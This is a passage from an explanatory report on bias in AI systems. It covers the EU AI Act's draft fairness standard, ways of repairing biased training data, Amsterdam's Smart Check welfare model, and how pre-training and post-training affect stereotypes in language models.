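Setting the limit in advance prevents a company from measuring a gap of 11 percentage points and then declaring 12 acceptable. The draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable. Suppose a provider allows the false negative rate for disabled applicants to exceed everyone else's by up to 10 points. It tests its tool on ten suitable disabled applicants and the tool misses two of them, the same 20% as for other people. A conventional significance test would find no difference. But with only ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 56%, so the provider would have to test more people to show that the gap is within its limit.

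The draft is weaker on what happens after a company sells its tool. It requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore comply without discovering that employers were ignoring its tool's recommendations of women. DIN's summary says the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. The starting list from the Charter limits that discretion, but the companies still choose the metric and the tolerance.

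### The case for leaving the detail to standards

Defenders of this arrangement argue that a statute should not contain formulas. A test suitable for a credit model could be useless for a system that reads X-rays, and amending the AI Act for each kind of system would take years. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, explain that legislators can keep the law general while standards bodies, which have more technical expertise and can move faster, set the details. Companies gain legal certainty, and the EU can cooperate more easily with standards bodies elsewhere.

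Two University of Amsterdam studies published in February 2026 suggest that people who work with data want this kind of help. In the first, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data, mostly as data scientists or engineers, and four were legal or compliance staff at audit firms. The interviews lasted about an hour and included invented scenarios, such as a dataset of unclear origin, so that people could speak frankly without discussing their employers' failings.

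The practitioners struggled to turn legal principles into engineering tasks. Their data passed through many disconnected systems, their tools did not cover what the law required, and technical and legal teams were unsure who was responsible for what. Companies tended to work on data quality when an audit was approaching rather than throughout a project.

The second study, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 180 practitioners in the EU online. It again found gaps between what practitioners did and what regulators expected. Respondents wanted better integrated tools and closer cooperation between technical and legal staff.

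Both studies rely on what people say about their work, and neither tested data quality. The interviewees came mainly through professional contacts and industry events, and only one worked at a company with fewer than 500 employees. The results may therefore understate the difficulties of small vendors, which often have no legal department. A standard could help engineers apply the law by specifying which checks to run and what evidence to keep, but it could not determine who in a company has the authority to stop a launch when a check fails.

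### Who should define fairness?

The objection is that choosing between equal selection rates and equal error rates is a political decision, which members of standards committees were not elected to make. According to Davis and Schmidt, a committee that makes the choice itself arguably lacks legitimacy, but one that waits for companies, campaigners and other interests to agree may never finish. They also warn that a standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many settings in which companies use AI. In January 2025, the Commission tried to address part of the problem with a draft decision telling CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

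The October draft lets each provider choose its own metric. This avoids imposing one definition of fairness on everyone, but it leaves a political decision to companies. Napolitano objects that the people affected have no right to know in advance which definition a provider chose, or what level of error it considers acceptable. The bias profile goes only to the authorities, so a woman whom the hiring firm's model rejected would not learn that the firm had chosen equal opportunity and accepted a gap of 20 percentage points in selection rates. A regulator could at least challenge the justification that the provider must give for its choice, but it would need its own view of what makes a justification inadequate.

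In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also complained about the secrecy of the drafting process to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group was concerned that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who is working on the standards and do not publish minutes. It also argued that the European Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

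Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, took the point about secrecy seriously. In a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she noted that harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it did not decide whether the same applies to the agendas, minutes and lists of participants from the drafting process.

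Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work before approving it and is trying to involve civil society more. She nevertheless encouraged it to press for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

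Publishing the minutes would let outsiders see which companies had argued for which metric, and would make it easier to object while the draft can still change. It would not give the committee a mandate to settle what equality law requires, and courts need not treat the committee's answer as final. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but that presumption does not extend to discrimination claims. A firm that met every limit in its own bias profile could still have to justify to a court why its model selected 50% of the men and 30% of the women.

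## Can bias be removed by changing the data?

Article 10 requires developers to take "appropriate measures" against the biases they find in their data, but does not name any. For models that score or classify people, the standard repairs are to collect more data or to resample, relabel or reweigh the existing data. These repairs work best when they replace missing or wrong information with correct information. Repairs that only shift the balance of existing records are cheaper but less dependable, as Amsterdam discovered when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

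### Four ways to repair a dataset

| Repair | What the developer does | Fault it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data | Adds real records of people from a neglected group | Underrepresentation | The new labels are correct |
| Resampling | Copies some existing records or drops others | Underrepresentation, or unequal rates of the favourable label | The existing records are typical of their group |
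| Relabelling | Changes labels that seem wrong | Label bias | Someone can tell which labels are wrong |
| Reweighing | Gives some records more influence in training than others | Unequal rates of the favourable label | The rates ought to be equal |

Suppose the hiring firm obtains the files of another 900 women judged by the same managers. If the managers wrongly rejected 23 of every 100 women, the firm will add 207 wrongful rejections to its data. Ceccon and colleagues warned of this danger.

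New data is more useful when a model has too little information to make good predictions about a group. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) points out that a developer can look for new features as well as records of more people. Gestational diabetes, for example, helps predict heart disease in women. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public bodies. Some had collected extra records, but few had looked for extra features, which are often very expensive to collect.

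Resampling adds no new people. If 6 of the firm's 200 records come from disabled applicants, the firm could copy them until it had 22, about 10% of the enlarged dataset. The model would still learn about disability from six people, and each unusual detail in their CVs would count almost four times. To reach 10% by dropping records instead, the firm would have to discard 140 of the other 194. Resampling is still popular, perhaps because it is easy. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found it in 20.7% of the open-source projects it examined, more than any other change to the data.

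Relabelling can mean having assessors review the files, which produces new evidence about who was suited. It can also be purely statistical, as in the "massaging" procedure that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012. The developer trains a model on the original labels and uses it to rank everyone. The developer then changes the label of the highest-ranked rejected woman to "hired" and that of the lowest-ranked hired man to "rejected", and repeats this until the hiring rates for men and women match.

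In the hiring example, that takes ten pairs of changes and leaves 40 "hired" labels for each sex. If the managers missed only 3 suited women, at least seven of the ten women would get a wrong label. So would at least five of the ten men, because 45 of the 50 men the firm hired were suited. Weerts points out that even if we suspect that prejudice influenced past hiring, we do not know which CVs it affected. She concludes that if labels are biased, we need new data from assessors with better training and instructions. Collecting it is slow and expensive, since several people may have to judge the same case, and the real outcome may not be known for years.

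### Reweighing the hiring records

Kamiran and Calders also proposed reweighing, which leaves every record and label as it is. The developer gives each record a weight:

Weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would fall into a combination, such as "woman and hired", if sex and hiring were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share. Half of the firm's records are women's, and 80 of the 200 applicants were hired, so the expected share of hired women is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Their actual share is 0.15, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.15, or about 1.33.

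| Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hired women | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 40 |
| 70 rejected women | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 60 |
| 50 hired men | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 50 rejected men | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 60 |

In training, a mistake on a hired woman's record now counts 1.33 times as much as an ordinary mistake. The weighted hiring rate is 40% for both sexes.

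A model trained on these weighted records can still select men and women at very different rates. Suppose its only feature is whether someone has an engineering degree, and the firm's past decisions were as follows:

| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| With an engineering degree | 45 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Without one | 5 of 40 | 6 of 70 |

The model scores each applicant by the hiring rate of past applicants with the same qualification. Without weights, applicants with a degree score 0.77 and those without one score 0.10. With weights, the scores change only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.11. If the cut-off is 0.50, both versions accept everyone with a degree and nobody else. Among applicants like these, the firm would select 60% of the men and 30% of the women. That is a ratio of 0.5, lower than the 0.6 in the managers' own decisions.

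Reweighing removed the overall link between sex and hiring from the data, but the links between sex and engineering degrees and between those degrees and hiring remained, and the model used both. Whether the result is unfair depends on whether the job requires the degree.

The weights also contain no information about who was suited, because the firm calculates them from the managers' decisions. A firm that uses a more elaborate way of choosing weights must still decide what counts as fair. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) concludes that how well such weights work depends on the fairness objective.

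### Deleting the protected attribute and its proxies

The model in that example never used sex, so deleting sex from the records would have changed nothing, because the degree acted as a proxy for it. Ferrara proposes a test of whether deleting an attribute has worked. The developer calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each person's score, then trains a second model to infer the person's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the original model is still treating the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates.

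Developers can also delete the proxies. Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute from each of two datasets and retrained their models. In the Adult data, with marital status as the attribute, this greatly reduced the gaps in both selection rates and true positive rates. Adult has a "relationship" field with values such as "husband" and "wife", which could reveal marital status on its own. In the Folktables employment data, where the proxies were weak, removing the strongest one made almost no difference. The researchers had predicted both results from the datasets' bias profiles, which suggests that developers could check in advance whether removing a proxy is likely to help.

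Removing proxies can also remove useful information. A record of gestational diabetes reveals a patient's sex, but a heart disease model trained without it could be worse at identifying women at risk. Years of experience may correlate with an applicant's sex and still matter for the job.

Deleting features may not reduce the gap. Weerts notes that if the outcome a model predicts is correlated with a protected attribute, the model will reproduce the correlation from the remaining features. An organisation that cannot justify the resulting difference must either stop using an algorithm or build a new one that predicts something else. The developers of the American health care algorithm did the latter when they stopped predicting costs alone.

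Some methods keep a feature but remove the part of it that is related to the protected attribute. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) describes one that uses linear regression to find and exclude these "biased components". In a simple version, a firm subtracts the average career break for each sex from each person's break. If women's breaks average two years and men's average six months, a woman with a three-year break and a man with an eighteen-month break both get a value of one year. Women with breaks of different lengths still get different values, but the average value is the same for both sexes.

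But the firm has to know every new applicant's sex to make this adjustment. The adjustment also treats a three-year break as worse for a man than for a woman, which again raises the legal doubts about repairs that use group membership. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a more complex alternative, in which developers train a model to convert the features into new ones that obscure sensitive information but still help with prediction. The new features may be hard to interpret, so a rejected applicant could find it harder to learn what counted against her.

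### Synthetic records

Developers can also invent records for a group that has too few. An older method, SMOTE, takes a real record, finds a similar one with the same label and creates a new record with values between theirs. If the firm hired two disabled applicants, one with four years of experience and one with eight, SMOTE might create a third hired applicant with six. Newer methods train a generative model to produce whole tables or images.

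Synthetic records are less repetitive than copies, but all their information comes from the real data and from whatever the generator learned elsewhere. If the firm had hired only one of its six disabled applicants, SMOTE would have no second record of a hired disabled applicant to combine with hers. If the firm had rejected the other five out of prejudice, a generator that imitates its records would produce more wrongful rejections.

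The method is more promising where labels are reliable and images of a group are scarce. In 2024 Ira Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind added generated images to the training data for models that analyze tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The models became more accurate and the gaps between groups narrowed, particularly on images from sources unlike the training data. The evidence is less encouraging for tabular data about people. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) includes synthetic samples among the common data repairs and notes that it is often difficult to improve fairness with such repairs without harming overall performance.

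### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on a model for real decisions and let outsiders examine the results. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reports a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger proportion of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

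The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 features, including applicants' assets, their previous benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postal codes. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also had its own guide to testing models for bias, *The Fairness Handbook* (Muhammad, 2022). The main opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

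The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies several weaknesses in these records. The label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and officials might have applied it wrongly to foreigners more often than to Dutch people. The records were also unrepresentative, because more than half had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

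The city defined fairness as an equal share of each group being wrongly flagged. Other definitions gave different pictures of the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

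Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model had not prevented this. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

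The developers then reweighed the training data by nationality. Among the applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for the other applications. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the developers had corrected for nationality only. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighing had widened that gap. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about a similar problem, writing that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

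In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

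The excess investigations probably occurred because most of the training records were of cases worth investigating, and a cut-off that suited those records would be too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

The change in the bias's direction is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the weights did not account for. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. A gap at least that wide would appear about one time in 13 even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. The journalists also had to rely on totals the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

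Smart Check is therefore good evidence that equal error rates on old applications may not last, but it doesn't tell us much about how often reweighing fails. A different sampling method might have helped more. Weerts writes that when past policy determined which cases entered a dataset, reweighing can sometimes correct the imbalance if the data cover enough of the population. Usually, though, the organisation needs a new, randomly selected sample. Amsterdam could have collected one before training the model, but this would have had the same drawbacks as random checks on childcare claims.

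The city never updated its public description of Smart Check to reflect the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do.

### Repairing the data or repairing the model

Developers can also change the model instead of the data. For example, they can add a penalty for unequal results to the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. *Evolved Sample Weights* describes a version with two models. The first makes predictions, the second learns to infer the protected attribute from those predictions, and the developer trains the first to make the second fail.

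Another way is to change the cut-off after training. In the example where a cut-off of 80 points selected 20 men and 10 women, the firm could lower the women's cut-off until it selected 20 women. A narrower version, reject option classification, changes only decisions close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain.

Data repairs have a practical advantage because a developer can use the repaired dataset with any type of model. They were the most common kind of repair in the open-source projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, at 37.9%, compared with 17.2% for changes to a model's output. But in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) say that researchers have paid less attention to data repairs than to other repairs and lack standard tools for evaluating them. Oldfield et al. built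 such a tool, FairPrep, for comparing data repairs on tables of data.

In existing tests, no approach worked best in every case. In 2023, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods of all kinds for reducing bias. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced the model's performance in 53%. In a quarter of cases, both got worse. The following year, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt reported a clearer result from thousands of tests on tabular data. When they compared methods on equal terms, none offered a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than adjusting the cut-offs after training.

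That is a strong argument against complicated repairs, but it has two limits. Separate cut-offs require the developer to know each person's group when making the decision, and US employment law forbids them. The tests also measure errors against the labels in the dataset, so if those labels are wrong, the best-performing method equalises the wrong thing most efficiently. In the hiring example, it might equalise the chances of men and women whom the managers would have liked.

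Ceccon and colleagues tested only one data repair, removing proxies, and did not compare data repairs with changes to the model. Their results support diagnosing the fault before choosing a remedy. Diagnosis matters, according to Weerts, because a penalty for unequal error rates works the same way whether the model has too little information about one group, the groups have different base rates, or the labels are wrong. The penalty will achieve little if the model lacks information, and it may help the wrong people if the labels are wrong.

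None of the 14 professionals whom Weerts interviewed used standard debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to. They preferred to find the cause of a difference and address it. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts also suggests that preventing fraud might be better than optimising a model to catch people who commit it.

### Equality by making one group worse off

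A developer can also close a gap between groups without helping anyone. Suppose a model detects cancer in 90 of 100 white patients and 70 of 100 Black patients who have it. If the developer makes the model miss another 20 white patients, the detection rates will be equal, but no Black patient will be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. A developer is unlikely to do it on purpose, but an automated method designed only to minimise the gap may do it because it is the easiest way.

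*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites an evaluation of image classifiers in which bias repairs made results fairer by reducing performance for every group. The same thing happened to one of the Compas models that Ceccon and colleagues trained on damaged labels.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that this is a fault in the target, and that developers should aim to improve results for the worst-off group. A hospital could require the model to find at least 85% of cancers in every group, instead of demanding equal detection rates. Making the model worse for white patients would not help meet that requirement. The developer would have to improve it for Black patients, perhaps by collecting more of their scans, or lower the cut-off and accept more false alarms.

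This reply works less well for jobs, because a firm with 80 vacancies cannot hire more women without hiring fewer men. But a loss to one group is not levelling down if someone else gains from it. If the managers missed 23 suited women and the firm corrects its labels, suited women will get some jobs that would otherwise have gone to men. A developer can distinguish levelling down from this kind of transfer by reporting each group's results before and after the repair, along with the gap between them.

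## Does changing the training data change a language model's stereotypes?

Resampling, relabelling and reweighing all need labelled records of people. The text a language model learns from has no such records, but developers can still change it by removing documents or rewriting sentences. In experiments, swapping gendered words weakened models' stereotypes about jobs, while most filters had small and inconsistent effects. But weaker stereotypes do not necessarily lead to fairer decisions. Many recent models favour Black and female job applicants, the opposite of what the stereotypes in their training text would suggest.

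### Why dataset rules are hard to apply to web text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large text collection. In post-training, they train it further on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, pre-trained its small open model OLMo 2 1B on about 4 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 20,000 years to read them all.

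Developers can check some qualities of even a very large dataset, because a random sample can show how much of the text is abusive. But several criteria in Article 10 are harder to apply because they have no clear meaning for web text. A label error rate requires labels that can be wrong. In pre-training, the label at each point is the next word, so "The nurse said she was tired" contains no error, even though it adds to a stereotype. A representation gap requires a target population, and it is unclear whether the text should represent the people who write online, the people who will use the model or the people it will describe. Most web pages also don't state the author's sex or ethnicity.

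The developer also cannot know whether customers will use the model to write stories or rank job applicants, so it cannot judge whether the data suit the purpose. EU legislators partly avoided these problems by not applying Article 10 to general-purpose models as such.

Cleaning the text can make it less representative. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, excludes every page that contained a word on a blocklist. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist had removed about 42% of the documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in White American English.

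### How researchers score stereotypes

Many studies use CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other does not. One pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The researcher calculates how probable the model finds each sentence and counts how often the stereotyped one wins:

Bias score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher / all pairs

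Longer sentences are less probable, so researchers often divide the logarithm of each sentence's probability by its length in bytes (roughly, characters). Suppose the 33-character "old" sentence has a logarithm of −33 and the 35-character "young" sentence has one of −36.75. The results are −1.00 and −1.05. The "old" sentence has the higher result, so the pair counts as stereotyped. A model with no overall preference should score about 50%.

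The score doesn't measure how strong each preference is. A model that slightly prefers the stereotype in 60% of pairs gets the same score as one that strongly prefers it in 60%.

StereoSet, another common test, adds a meaningless option. For example, it compares "The chess player was Asian" with "The chess player was Hispanic" and "The chess player was fox". The third sentence helps detect a model that has learned no English, which might score 50% on stereotypes just as an unbiased model would. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) describes one version of the test that changes a single word and another that changes a whole sentence.

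Both tests have known faults. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2021 that in many of the pairs, the stereotype was unclear or the sentences differed in more than one way. Other researchers have since revised the English CrowS-Pairs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that most such tests cover only English, and that material written by crowdworkers varies in quality and may carry the writers' own biases.

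### When stereotypes appear in training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how training affects these scores. It tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saved during training. The table shows some of the CrowS-Pairs results for OLMo 2 1B. Mid-training is a short phase on selected text between pre-training and post-training.

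| Point in training | All 1,677 pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 7% of pre-training | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

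The model's overall bias score rose by 13.6 percentage points during pre-training, including 12 points in the first 7% of training. The model was learning basic English over the same period. Its bias score and its ability to predict the last word of a passage rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints. A developer could not avoid the stereotypes by stopping training early, because the model would not be much use yet.

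The untrained model in the first row has learned nothing about religion, yet it chose the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs. Something about the sentences themselves, such as their length or rare words, must therefore affect the test's results. The final religion score of 44.1% is more than twice the untrained model's score, even though it is below 50% and so looks like a slight preference against stereotypes.

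Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the model's preferences followed the training text. For each example, they used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly the group word (such as "Italy") was associated with the stereotyped term ("lazy") and with its opposite ("diligent"). They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. After allowing for word frequency and sentence length, they found that the model tended to prefer the stereotype more often where the text linked the words more strongly. Untrained models did not show this correlation, but it was significant from the 2,000th training step onward in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, an older open model.

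This kind of correlation does not prove that the word pairs caused the preference, because text that often links two words probably expresses the same idea in other ways too.

### Filtering and mixing the text

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size and design, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different recipe. Some recipes left out one source, some mixed two collections, and others kept only the documents that a program had rated as high quality. The results include these:

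| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, a mixture of web pages, code, forums and other sources | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan, a set of instruction examples | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Falcon+CC, a web collection | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline, another web collection | 59.2% | 61.9% |
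| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Keeping the top 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM-Baseline. Chance could explain both changes, since the margins of error overlap. The researchers also tested ten smaller models that learned from identical text and differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and the order of its training data. The overall scores of those ten models ranged over 3.94 points.

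Individual types of bias varied even more. Across the ten seeds, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs of this type, so the highest and lowest scores differ by just 14 pairs. No one could have predicted from the dataset alone which of these models would look biased.

Removing a source from the training data reduced some stereotypes and made others worse. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. Without Flan, the overall CrowS-Pairs score dropped slightly, while the score for physical appearance rose. Mixing collections also had unpredictable effects. A model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either collection alone.

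The strict educational filter was the exception, cutting the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, well beyond the margin of error. A looser version that kept 10% of documents cut it to 55.4%. But the strict filter lowered the StereoSet score by only two points, and a developer that needs trillions of tokens may be unable to discard 97% of its text, as that filter does. These results suggest that a filter can reduce some stereotypes, but that a rule simply requiring "high-quality" text would not reliably do so.

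The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and the recipe comparison used models with about one billion, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The researchers also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test, but it was unreliable for early checkpoints because the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question.

### Swapping words in the text

Counterfactual data augmentation is a more direct fix. The developer copies sentences that mention a group, swaps the group terms and adds the copies to the training data. For example, if the data contains "The nurse said she was tired", the developer adds "The nurse said he was tired". If 300 sentences pair "nurse" with "she" and 100 pair it with "he", the enlarged dataset will have 400 of each. A variant replaces the original sentences with the altered copies instead of keeping both.

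In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of pre-training for Pythia models of several sizes, after replacing masculine pronouns in the data with feminine ones. Gender bias on the CrowS-Pairs benchmark fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer family of models when pronouns were swapped only in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Before the swap, the models handled sentences that fit a stereotype more accurately than sentences that contradicted it. The swap narrowed this difference for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions.

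These experiments are the best evidence that training text causes the stereotypes, because the researchers changed one feature of the text and the models changed in the expected direction. They also show that later training can weaken stereotypes learned early. OLMo 2 1B picked up most of its measured bias in the first 7% of pre-training, but Biderman and colleagues weakened gender bias in Pythia by changing only the last 7%.

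Swapping can also reduce bias in a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between sentences about men and women. Adding pronoun-swapped copies to the training data cut the gap to 0.7 points but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Having a language model write the new examples left a gap of 1.9 points but produced the most accurate of the three classifiers.

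The technique works best for English pronouns. In Spanish, changing a female nurse to a male one turns "la enfermera cansada" into "el enfermero cansado", so the program has to change the article, the noun and the adjective. Words for religion, ethnicity and disability don't form neat pairs like "he" and "she". Automatic swapping can also produce false sentences, such as one in which a king gives birth, and it would introduce historical errors if a developer applied it to biographies.

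A model may also score better on a bias test because its general language ability has declined. Nicholas Meade and colleagues compared debiasing methods, including this one, in 2022 and found that improvements on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet often came with such a decline. The methods were also less consistent at reducing biases other than gender bias.

### What post-training changes

Most companies that use language models cannot change the pre-training text, and repeating pre-training is expensive even for the developer. Post-training is much cheaper. It usually starts with examples of good answers, then uses pairs of answers in which one is better, and may end with tasks that a program can check, such as math problems.

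Yahia and colleagues found that post-training largely preserved the stereotypes they measured. In OLMo 2 1B, the overall score barely changed, though the gender score rose and the race score fell. In three small models, they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Values from the pre-trained version of a model restored the preference in the post-trained version almost as well as that version's own values did, and vice versa. This suggests that post-training left the underlying association in place.

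D'Souza tried to remove stereotypes from two small models by switching off the neurons most involved in stereotyping, but this barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotyped output.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they tested which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and that does not show what the model will write in answer to a question. Effects are larger in studies of written output.

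One such study, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the narratives, the prompt left out the worker's gender. In those, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times the pre-trained version's odds after the first post-training stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third.

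The ranking of occupations stayed much the same. For example, if the pre-trained model made 40% of professors and 2% of carpenters women, multiplying the odds by 3.1 would raise those shares to about 67% and 6%. The model would write about many more women, but nearly all carpenters would still be men. Marion Thaler and colleagues found something similar in an earlier OLMo model. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary of that work, pre-training amplified the gender associations in the text, and instruction training evened out the numbers somewhat without removing the stereotypes.

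Gadhia and colleagues also examined the 2.1 million examples from the first post-training stage. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. A developer who counted the genders in each occupation would have wrongly expected the model to write about more men. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on inspecting data. The study covers only one family of models, and the researchers chose the occupations partly because the pre-trained model already tended to give them to women.

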